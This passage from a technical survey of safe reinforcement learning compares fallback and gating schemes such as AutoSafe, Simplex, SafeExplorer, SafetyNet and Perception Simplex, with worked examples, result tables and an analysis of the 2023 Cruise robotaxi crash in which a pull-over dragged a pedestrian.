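Hard switching sometimes earned a higher reward than AutoSafe. At a threshold of 0.75 on the four-legged robot, Simplex earned 1,969.6, while AutoSafe hardly did better than the fallback alone. This may be because AutoSafe used the fallback too early, a problem Jäger and colleagues warn of. But a p of 25 would have made the blend almost a hard switch, so training evidently missed a better solution that the rule allows.

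Simplex also had the higher return on glucose at every threshold. The gate may explain little of this difference, because at a threshold of 1 both methods always run the same fallback, yet their glucose returns differ by 11.8, more than the 7.2 at a threshold of 0.

### Does hard switching disturb learning?

Cao and colleagues argue that frequent takeovers by the fallback make the training data change abruptly, so the critic cannot fit them and the learner stops improving. To test this on cart-pole, they varied the distance between the two controllers' goals. The fallback always returned the cart to the center, while the learned controller earned its reward at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the center.

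With the blend, the learner handled all three targets, and the fallback's weight fell steadily during training. With the hard switch, takeovers became less frequent at first, but for targets of 0.1 and 0.2 m the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, around the time the critic's training error rose sharply. The blend's trained sharpness p was higher for the more distant targets, which reduced the fallback's weight in states where the fallback pulled the cart the wrong way. On the standard cart-pole task, w rose mainly when the margin fell below about 0.3.

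One reason for the difference is how much of the training signal reaches the actor. The blend multiplies the gradient for the learned action by 1 − w, so the gradient weakens towards the edge but vanishes only where w is 1. Under a hard switch, the gradient is zero whenever the fallback is in control.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, called action aliasing, in filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions lead to the same executed action, so the critic cannot distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one. A switch to a fixed fallback is a more extreme case, since every rejected action leads to the same result.

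Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with such a filter. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, or the training program can calculate gradients through it. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment clearly did better on three of four tasks, because the gradient through the filter vanishes in the direction in which the filter corrects the action. Adding a penalty that grows with the squared size of the correction, or a similar training term, improved training through the filter on all four tasks. AutoSafe also trains through its safety layer but avoids the vanishing gradient because its factor of 1 − w is the same in every direction.

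*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), however, proves that a perfect filter does not lower the return a learner can eventually reach. A perfect filter replaces every action that would lead out of the largest set of recoverable states and leaves all other actions alone. The executed behavior is therefore always safe, so it cannot earn more than the best safe controller. The learner can match that return because the filter would not change any of the best safe controller's actions. So an algorithm that converges to the best controller in ordinary environments also finds the best safe one in the filtered environment.

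In their tests, a simulated wheeled robot drove to a goal among pillars or circled inside a walled square. Before each action, their strictest filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the robot could still stop safely. With this filter, the robot had no violations in five training runs on either task. Its final return was at least as high as unfiltered SAC's, and it also learned faster on the circling task. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) likewise found that training with a predictive filter improved both learning speed and final performance.

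These results are consistent with the stalled cart-pole because the Simplex gate in the AutoSafe tests is far from a perfect filter. It checks only the current state, so once the margin reaches the threshold, it rejects harmless actions along with dangerous ones. Its ellipsoid also leaves out some recoverable states. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers the return after unlimited training, not how quickly a learner reaches it.

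The computing times suggest that the gate was restrictive. On the quadrotor, Simplex took an average of 0.31 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.70 for SAC alone. Cao and colleagues explain that while the fallback is in control, Simplex runs only a quick matrix multiplication and no network. If a step with the network takes equally long in both cases, the learned controller was in control for at most about 11% of the steps. The times come from a single run, but they are consistent with the returns. Simplex earned 17.5 on this task, hardly more than the 11.2 of the fallback alone, and the learner may have failed simply because it seldom flew the drone.

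The cart-pole results also suggest that more frequent takeovers do not always do more harm. As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.75, which brings the fallback in earlier, the average return under Simplex rose from 384.5 to 430.5, and its standard deviation fell from 127.9 to 2.4. AutoSafe still did better, with an average return of 469.4 at the 0.75 threshold.

The experiments therefore show only that this particular switch disturbed learning, not that hard switching does so in general. A better test would compare AutoSafe with a switch that checks each proposed action and penalizes the rejected ones, as Neural Simplex does.

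### Training on a physical cart-pole

Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a real cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi on the machine ran the controller 50 times a second, while a workstation trained the networks and periodically sent updated parameters. In all three runs, the system operated safely as its performance improved and the fallback's weight fell.

The control rate is realistic for small machines because AutoSafe does not solve an optimization problem at each step. In the simulated tests, it took 2.8 to 4.3 milliseconds to compute an action, while the barrier filter took 8.0 to 8.9.

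The physical test shows that the training process works with real sensors and delays. It is not a hard test of safety, because cart-pole is one of the two tasks on which both AutoSafe and Simplex avoided violations at every threshold in simulation. AutoSafe's violations depended on the threshold for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot, but those tasks have so far run only in simulation.

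## A learned value estimate that decides when to fall back

RL-AR and AutoSafe use a critic to train the fallback's weight. A critic's estimate can also directly determine which controller acts at each step. Two methods from 2026 do this with a hard switch. They need neither a model of the system nor a recoverable region. Their main theorem is that the system eventually reaches a goal, which differs from the main theorem of Simplex.

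### A test on the critic's estimate

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) adds such a gate to a trained controller. The critic saved with the controller estimates the return from the current state if the learned controller keeps running. The designer supplies a goal set, such as the states in which a pendulum is nearly upright, and a fallback that reliably reaches it, though perhaps slowly or with a low return.

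The gate stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step t, it applies these rules:

1. If the state is in the goal set, the fallback acts (w = 1).
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the learned controller acts (w = 0) and the estimate becomes the new reference.
3. If the estimate falls short, the learned controller still acts with probability pλᵗ. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

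The number λ is a rate of decay below 1, not a share of control. The random allowance in the third rule keeps small errors in the critic from shutting out a good controller too early. With ν = 1 and no random allowance, a run might begin like this:

| Step | Critic's estimate | Reference before the test | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 | 1 |
| 1 | −19.5 | −20 | 1 |
| 2 | −18.7 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | −18.9 | −18.7 | 1 |
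| 4 | −17 | −18.7 | 0 |

The fallback was in control before step 2, so its own progress raised the estimate enough for the learned controller to take over.

### Why the system still reaches its goal

The theorem requires the critic's estimates to have an upper limit, which a designer can enforce by clipping them. It also requires that, under the fallback, the system's distance to the goal set tends to zero with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state. The combined controller then has the same property, with the same ε.

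The proof bounds the number of times the learned controller can act. Each time the critic's estimate passes the test, the reference rises by at least ν. If the estimates cannot exceed 0, they can pass at most 20 times in the run in the table. The probabilities pλᵗ have a finite sum, p/(1 − λ), so the random allowance is also used only finitely many times (with probability 1, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma). After the learned controller's last action, the fallback stays in control permanently and reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in.

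This argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate. A bad critic may make poor use of the learned controller, but it cannot keep that controller active forever. Malaniya and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the critic's estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 200 times ν. Every run still reached the goal. The return dropped markedly only on two of the four tasks at the highest noise level, where it came close to the fallback's return on its own.

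However, a finite number of steps can still be longer than an episode. In the pendulum experiment, ν is 0.0155 and the upper limit on the estimates is 0. If the critic values the starting state at −100, the estimate can pass the test about 6,450 times, but an episode lasts 200 steps. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the fallback takes over permanently before the episode ends.

### Danger on the way to the goal

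Like a proof of stability, a proof that the system eventually reaches a goal does not rule out dangerous states on the way. Suppose the temperature x of a process follows x(next) = 0.9x + u, with u between −1 and +1 and an operating limit of x = 6. The process cools by itself, so a fallback can bring it to zero from any temperature. If the learned controller heats at full power from x = 4, the next temperatures are 4.6, 5.14, 5.63 and 6.06. The process exceeds its limit at the fourth step, but the theorem still holds because the fallback later brings the temperature to zero.

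The temperature example from the first section violates the theorem's assumption about the fallback, because the fallback there cannot recover from temperatures above 5. The assumption also fails for any machine that can crash, because no controller can reach the goal after a crash. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not detect or prevent violations of limits, and that readers should not read its success rates as safety rates.

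A second theorem comes closer to a safety claim. If the fallback's average distance from the goal shrinks at a known rate, and the gate and critic meet further conditions, the combined controller's average distance is at most some bound Δ at every step. The probability of exceeding a distance R within T steps is then at most (T + 1)Δ/R. For T = 1,000, this is below 1 only if R is more than 1,001 times Δ, so the theorem is of little use for enforcing an operating limit. One of the conditions is that the random allowance is off whenever the critic's estimate is below its starting value, but the default implementation leaves it on.

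### Four tasks and three levels of training

The tests used four simulated tasks. For each task, the team saved three controllers (poorly, moderately and well trained) with their critics, and ran each setting 100 times. They chose λ so that the random allowance alone would give the learned controller a set share of the steps. The table shows the average return and the share of runs that ended in the goal set. The underwater vehicle must reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone that lowers its reward.

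| Task and learned controller | Fallback alone | Learned controller alone | Gate, 10% allowance | Gate, 95% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, well trained | −373 / 100% | −341 / 77% | −203 / 100% | −306 / 84% |
| Pendulum, poorly trained | −373 / 100% | −1,096 / 0% | −376 / 100% | −1,051 / 2% |
| Cart-pole swing-up, well trained | −763 / 100% | −625 / 92% | −481 / 100% | −518 / 99% |
| Cart-pole swing-up, poorly trained | −763 / 100% | −1,156 / 8% | −614 / 100% | −854 / 75% |
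| Underwater vehicle, well trained | −660 / 100% | −539 / 100% | −498 / 100% | −537 / 100% |
| Underwater vehicle, poorly trained | −660 / 100% | −5,824 / 5% | −1,889 / 100% | −5,647 / 10% |

With a good learned controller, the combination can outperform both the learned controller and the fallback. On the pendulum, the critic's test without the random allowance raised the return from the fallback's −373 to −215, even though the learned controller supplied only 12% of the actions. With poorly trained controllers, the gate did significantly worse than the fallback alone in 15 of 24 combinations of task and setting.

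The theorem covers every setting in the table, including the one in which only 2% of runs reached the goal. With a 95% allowance on the pendulum, the learned controller would get about 1,900 random turns in an endless run, but the episode ends after 200 steps, long before the allowance fades.

The poorly trained underwater vehicle shows why the success rate is a poor measure of safety. With a 10% allowance, it reached the goal in every run, but its return was almost three times as bad as the fallback's. The success rate doesn't count time spent in the contaminated zone, though the return doesn't show how much of the gap came from that time.

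A robot can also get a high return without ending at its goal. In the fourth task, a robot can get a bonus by catching a moving treasure before driving to its goal. With the well-trained controller, its return was 33.3 with a 10% allowance and 34.0 with a 70% allowance. It ended in the goal set in every run with the 10% allowance, but in only 6% of runs with the 70% allowance.

The team also trained controllers with a penalty for missing the goal and ran them without a fallback. Late in training, these controllers reached the goal in 99% to 100% of runs, but early in training they reached it in 0%, 97%, 1% or 79%, depending on the task. The gate's main advantage is therefore that it works before the controller has learned the task.

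### Phasing out the baseline during training

The same three researchers and a colleague had used a similar gate during training five months earlier. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026), training starts with a working baseline and ends with a network that runs without it. The critic scores the network's proposed action, so the test depends on that action as well as on the state. The reference value resets every episode. The network and critic train with an unmodified standard method such as SAC or TD3.

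A schedule raises p and λ between episodes until both equal 1. From then on, the random allowance always applies and the baseline never acts. The schedule makes the expected number of randomly allowed steps grow linearly, and the program solves for the λ that gives this number. Bolychev and colleagues recommend starting at about 20% of the steps. For episodes of 1,000 steps and p = 1, this gives:

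| Stage of the schedule | Randomly allowed steps | λ | Chance of a random turn at the end of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 0.995 | 0.7% |
| Halfway | 600 | 0.9989 | 32% |
| End | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |

Early in training, the network therefore acts mostly at the beginning of an episode, and the baseline usually has time to finish the task.

The same counting argument applies as long as λ is below 1, but only to an episode of unlimited length. Bolychev and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of the high success rates during training, not as a guarantee. As a rule of thumb, they suggest making episodes noticeably longer than the baseline's time to the goal plus p/(1 − λ) steps. Halfway through the schedule above, p/(1 − λ) is about 890, so if the baseline needs 200 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps is too short.

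Once λ reaches 1, the counting argument fails because nothing limits how many turns the network takes. Another theorem compares two runs from the same starting state, with training switched off. In one, the gate can still call the baseline, and in the other the network acts alone. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the network alone reaches the goal region and stays there. The drop relative to the assisted run depends on the expected distance between the two trajectories.

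Markov's inequality can give such a bound. Suppose the assisted run ends within 0.1 m of the goal with probability 0.99, and the assisted run and the network-only run end 0.05 m apart on average. The inequality then implies that they end more than 0.5 m apart with probability at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the network alone ends within 0.6 m of the goal with probability at least 0.89.

The condition is hard to check in advance. A network that relies on the baseline to correct its mistakes will drift away from the assisted trajectory when it runs alone, and the bound becomes useless. Measuring that drift requires solo runs, which would also show directly how often the network succeeds.

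In tests on continuous-control tasks, the method's returns matched or exceeded those of competing methods, including residual policy learning. It also had the highest success rates throughout training, including the last stage, which ran without the baseline. So the network can learn to perform these tasks without the baseline, although no theorem guarantees this.

### What a learner takes from being overridden

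A network that will eventually act alone has to learn from the fallback's takeovers. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues paired a trained network with a model-based safety controller, which took over when it predicted that the network would lead the system to an unsafe state. Frequent takeovers hurt performance, so they used data from the safety controller to repair the network, aiming to make takeovers rare or unnecessary while changing the network as little as possible. A year earlier, Neural Simplex had retrained its network on simulated penalties for rejected actions.

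*SafeExplorer* deals with a statistical problem that arises when a network keeps learning while a recovery controller intervenes. It builds on PPO, a standard method that samples actions from the network and makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected. PPO assumes the network chose every action it learns from.

Suppose the recovery controller takes over at some state and the robot survives with a good return. The recovery controller always acts in this state, so the network's output there can't affect the return, and the correct update for that state is zero. If the program treats the recovery action as the network's own, it will wrongly make the network more likely to choose that action. This also changes the network's behavior in other states, because its parameters are shared between states.

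A common way to correct for data from another controller is to weight each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two controllers. This fails if the recovery controller is deterministic, because it then has no probability density to divide by. *SafeExplorer* instead leaves the recovery steps out of the update but keeps their effect on the return:

gradient = average of (sum of ∇ log π(action | state) over the network's own steps) × return.

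Here π is the probability density that the network assigns to an action, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. This is unbiased because the probability of a whole run is a product of factors for the network's choices, the recovery controller's choices and the physics. Only the network's factors depend on its parameters, so the others drop out of the gradient.

The theorem requires a fixed recovery controller and a takeover rule that depends only on the state. It does not cover a Simplex monitor that checks the proposed action, because the chance of a takeover then depends on the network's parameters. In that case the learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, which is one of the two options Markgraf and colleagues compared.

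### Correcting the bias is not enough

The tests used three simulated robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the four-legged Go1. The recovery controller takes over when a robot's height or tilt leaves a safe region, which grows during training. The table gives the average reward late in training and the total number of falls throughout training.

| Training update | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
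|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps included | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
| Recovery steps left out | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
| Left out, with computed recovery value | 3,870 / 73 | 174 / 35,481 | 4,473 / 926 |
| The same, with soft-gated imitation | 2,645 / 1,215 | 663 / 11,745 | 4,142 / 2,044 |
| The same, with hard-gated imitation (the full method) | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

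The correction alone made results worse on HalfCheetah and Ant. It removes a false signal, but the network then learns nothing from the recovery steps about how to act near a fall. The biased version earned the highest reward on two of the three robots, though it fell much more often than the full method.

Two additions make up for the lost data. The first is a better estimate of the return at the moment the recovery controller takes over. If that controller and the physics are deterministic, the robot follows a single path until the network regains control. With rewards set to zero during recovery, the value at takeover is γᵏ times the value when the network regains control, where k is the number of recovery steps. If recovery takes 10 steps, γ is 0.99 and the later value is 50, the value at takeover is 45.2. The network can therefore learn that needing recovery lowers the return.

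The other addition makes the network imitate the recovery controller's actions, but only outside the safe region and only when the recovery succeeded. Neural Simplex kept all fallback actions out of its training data to avoid imitation. Imitation could do harm if the two controllers had different goals everywhere, as in AutoSafe's cart-pole experiment, but here it is limited to states where the robot must regain its balance.

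Filtering out failures matters most on the Ant, whose recovery controller fails in 8.7% of its interventions. Imitating successful recoveries raised the Ant's reward from 174 to 2,698. In one training run of each version, the Ant left the safe region 16,366 times with this imitation and 35,150 times without it. Replaying the recovery controller from those exits prevented a fall 91.3% of the time with imitation and 70.4% without it. The network seems to have learned to leave the safe region less often and, when it does leave, to be in states from which the recovery controller is more likely to succeed.

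### A negative result for soft gates

The hard gate in the table gives a recovery a weight of 1 in the imitation term if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The soft gate instead uses the change in the critic's value from before to after the recovery, γᵏV(after) − V(before), shifted so that the weights in each batch average zero. A positive weight makes the network more likely to copy the recovery actions, and a negative weight makes it less likely to.

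On all three robots, the soft gate led to more falls and less reward than the hard one. *SafeExplorer* attributes this to failed recoveries, which affect the network only under the soft gate. Results varied widely between runs, and the soft-gate averages come from five runs, compared with ten for the full method.

These gates weight only a training signal. In both versions, a hard switch determines which controller moves the robot, so this result concerns how much a network should learn from each recovery and is not evidence against blending actions with a continuous w.

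### Can the learner do without its fallback?

The full method and its recovery controller greatly reduced falls during training compared with PPO alone. But the recovery controller also had to learn its task, and it fell many times in the process:

| Robot | Falls with PPO alone | Falls with the full method | Falls while training the recovery controller | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
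| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8-fold |

Those earlier falls may do less harm if they happen in simulation or on a protected test rig, and several training runs can share one recovery controller. But a bad recovery controller can be worse than none. On another simulated walker, weak ones led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the network from learning the task. *SafeExplorer* recommends testing how often the recovery controller can prevent a fall before training begins.

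With the recovery controller switched off after training, the Ant still got a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times in the evaluation, while a network trained with PPO alone got 299 and fell 939 times. The Go1 network lost some reward without its recovery controller, which it still needed in about 5% of steps at the end of training.

A theorem in the paper bounds the difference in return between the network with and without recovery by

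2r_max × β/(1 − γ)².

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and β is the discounted share of time that the network alone would spend outside the safe region. For γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1%. β cannot be measured during training, because the recovery controller takes over whenever the network leaves the region. As with the bound of Bolychev and colleagues, the designer has to run the network alone to find out whether the bound is informative. The theorem also does not limit the number of falls. A designer who wants to remove the fallback therefore has to rely mainly on tests without it, preferably in simulation, and those tests may miss the rare situations the fallback was meant to handle.

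## Fallback controllers on public roads

In most tests so far, the software received the state of the system directly from a simulator. A car on a public road has to estimate from its sensors where the lanes and other road users are, and the learned controller, the fallback and the gate may all depend on that estimate. Public roads also produce situations that no designer thought to simulate.

### SafetyNet: written rules for a learned planner

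*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that a Toyota subsidiary tested in downtown San Francisco. The learned controller is a neural network trained to imitate 300 hours of human driving. It outputs a trajectory, a planned series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.

The gate is hand-written and checks every trajectory against these rules:

- Acceleration, curvature and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) must stay within limits that the team found by testing the vehicle.
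- The car must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another driver's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- The car's planned positions must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and it must keep minimum gaps in distance and time.

If the learned trajectory passes every check, the car executes it (w = 0). Otherwise, the fallback takes over (w = 1) and generates a set of trajectories that follow the lane, in which the car keeps its speed, keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, or makes an emergency stop. The software runs the same checks on these and executes the passing one closest to the learned trajectory. This method resembles the filter built on a control barrier function, but it chooses from a finite list. There is no proof that at least one candidate will always pass, and Vitelli and colleagues do not say what the car does if none passes.

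They tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded city driving that the network had not trained on. The numbers of events per 1,000 miles were:

| Event | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, and they were close to zero even for planners trained on as little as 5 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that the layer makes it safe to deploy even immature planners. That seems too strong for a rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles, although the count includes passing within 5 cm of something without contact. Vitelli and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to two gaps in the rules. The layer doesn't limit how close the car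 may drive to a lane boundary, and it doesn't fully allow for errors in predicting what others will do. In one simulated case, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance.

On the road, the car drove more than 150 miles with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. The test showed that the learned planner could merge, yield to pedestrians and steer around parked cars in real traffic. The test is weak evidence about the collision rate, because at the simulated rate a car would have about an even chance of driving 150 miles without a collision, and the safety drivers could also step in.

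### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of its analysis along with a law firm's report. The main events were:

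| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again in order to pull over |
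| 5.8 | Its wheel-speed sensors reveal a problem, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

To avoid the first impact, the car would have had to command braking at the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane, and Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical, noting that the car had tracked her as she stopped in the Nissan's path and could have treated this as a warning. Its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked them only for conflicts with the car's own path.

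The dragging resulted from the choice of fallback. After a collision, the software chose a stopping maneuver based partly on which side of the car was hit. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but after a side impact it pulled over to get out of traffic. The public part of Exponent's analysis describes thresholds and severity levels, which suggests that engineers wrote this gate by hand, but the company redacted most of the details.

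The gate chose the wrong maneuver because it had the wrong position for the pedestrian. She was on the ground, where the bodywork hid most of her from the collision detector's laser scanners. They could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the detector classified the impact as a side collision. Exponent names this misclassification as the root cause of the second movement and the poor tracking as a contributing factor. A map error also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but the map misplaced the edge of that lane.

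The fault therefore began in perception and caused harm through the gate. The pull-over worked as designed, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. But the design let the car move without confirming that nobody was underneath. The industry calls the goal of such a maneuver a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Here the car was already in the safer state, and the fallback took it out.

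A person could not have intervened in time, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the operators' permission to move, because it had just lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

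According to the law firm's report, this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. A 150-mile road test has almost no chance of revealing such a rare failure.

### Shared perception

The safety argument for Simplex depends on the measured state being correct. If the temperature sensor in the first section's example reads 2 degrees too low, a gate that should switch at a deviation of 3.33 degrees doesn't switch until the true deviation is 5.33. By then, even full cooling cannot recover the process. The fallback also receives the wrong temperature, so it may cool too little.

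A second controller doesn't help with such an error if it uses the same measurements. In SafetyNet, the planner and the rules both depend on the car's perception system. If that system misses a cyclist, the planner may steer into the cyclist's path, and the trajectory will pass the collision check. The simulated tests could not measure how often this happens, because they replayed recorded perception output. A cyclist missing from the recording would presumably also be missing from the simulated street, so the program would not count a collision.

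Suppose a perception system misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the gate uses the same system, the combination also misses one in 10,000. A separate detector that misses one in 1,000, independently of the first, would reduce this to one in 10 million. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the obstacles the first misses, perhaps because fog affects both, the rate is one in 100,000. The benefit of a second detector therefore depends mostly on how often the two fail together.

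The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian because its wheel sensors detected one wheel turning differently from the others. Her body had caused the mismatch, which the software treated as a malfunction. The wheel sensors could not identify a person, but they did not share the laser scanners' blind spot. Without this stop, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the law firm's report.

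### Perception Simplex: a separate obstacle detector

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues (2022) add a second detector whose limits they can calculate. They reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In each, the car either failed to detect an obstacle or ignored one.

Their detector contains no neural network. It uses a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with a vertical stack of lasers. The software compares the points that neighboring beams hit, starting with the lowest. The line between two such points is level on a flat road and vertical on the back of a truck. If the angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the software treats that point and all points above it as an obstacle.

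Because the detector relies on plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues can prove that it finds every obstacle taller than a minimum height, which increases with distance. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that filter out noise and group points into objects. The detector doesn't classify obstacles, since a car can avoid them without that information.

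The hand-written gate compares the two detectors. If the geometric detector finds an obstacle that the learned one has missed, and the car could hit it within the time the car needs to stop, the gate applies the brakes. Braking (w = 1) is the only fallback in this design.

Braking is enough only below a certain speed. If a is the braking deceleration, L the delay before braking starts and D the distance available, the car must satisfy vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D. The highest safe speed is therefore

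v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulated setup, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds and the limit came to 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 m. The scanner has a range of 100 m, but the obstacle was the back of a sedan, 0.75 m high, and the proof guarantees detection of something that low only at short range.

The limit depends on processing time and visibility. In the tests, the two parts of the safety layer took up to 48 milliseconds in total, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth, or 10 m, which would lower the limit to 12.1 m/s. Dense fog cuts the range to a hundredth, or 1 m. The guarantee would then no longer apply, because the scanner's lowest beam meets the road 3.9 m away.

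The researchers tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. Sixteen randomly chosen scenes in clear weather contained 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found all of them. In 153 of these cases, they judged that the label was larger than the object or misplaced.

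In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stopped vehicle, which in some runs was deleted from the learned detector's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the runs with the deleted vehicle had the same outcomes as braking from the first moment. Above that speed, they had more collisions than immediate braking did.

The theorem covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered a pedestrian thrown sideways into the lane. It also requires at least one beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of Waymo's main scanner reaches the road 6.7 m away, so the guarantee excludes a person directly in front of the car or under it. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding scanners lower on the car. Finally, the gate releases the brakes once the learned system has detected the obstacle, even if the car is about to hit it. The safety layer has no way to compare hitting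 a deer with crashing into another vehicle, so that decision is left to the learned planner.

### Synergistic Simplex: learned information in the safety layer

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a parked car that is not in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proposed two links between the learned system and the safety layer to reduce these unnecessary stops.

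When the safety layer rejects a plan, it sends the location of the missed obstacle to the planner, which generates a new plan. The car executes the new plan if it passes the check and brakes otherwise. As in the original Simplex, this is safe provided the check is correct and a safe action always exists.

The other link sends the learned lane markings to the safety layer. An obstacle in the car's own lane still triggers the brakes. For an obstacle in a neighboring lane, the safety layer only releases the throttle, and it ignores anything further away.

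Safety standards normally forbid the use of unverified learned information in a safety layer. Synergistic Simplex allows it only from functions that are independent of the one being monitored, meaning that neither function uses the other's output. Lane detection meets this condition because it does not feed the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee of Perception Simplex still holds if the learned obstacle detector fails while lane detection works. Synergistic Simplex excludes information from any function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one error could then affect both detectors.

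If learned lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex, because the lane error can disable its safety layer. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5 when there is no safety layer, and the lane error disables the safety layer with probability 0.5. The paper's formulas then give an accident probability of 0.6 with no safety layer, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But if an error places an obstacle in the wrong lane, Synergistic Simplex may only release the throttle where Perception Simplex would have braked.

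Independence in this sense also doesn't rule out failures with a common cause. In the test system, a single end-to-end network produces both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. A fault in the input or in shared layers of the network could corrupt both outputs. The theorem assumes that lane detection is correct, so it doesn't cover this case.

The tests used a driving simulator with no other traffic, in clear daylight. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system had 10 runs per experiment:

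| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions / routes completed | Obstacle beside the lane: collisions / routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| With lane information | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 |

Lane information thus prevented most of the unnecessary stops. The cars that finished took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. No car with either safety layer completed a route with an obstacle in the lane, because the test ended once the car had stopped. Zero collisions in 10 runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level, so the safety claim depends on the theorem.

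The team had to test the second-chance link in a different simulator because the end-to-end network cannot accept constraints. There, the car got past the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. Success depended on the planner starting a lane change before the car reached the braking zone. No test combined the two links in one system.

### Attacks on the monitor

Perception Simplex covers only accidental faults. Bansal and colleagues exclude spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false signals to the LiDAR, because it can violate the assumption that each beam returns from the first solid object it meets. Neither version of the design includes a test against an attacker.

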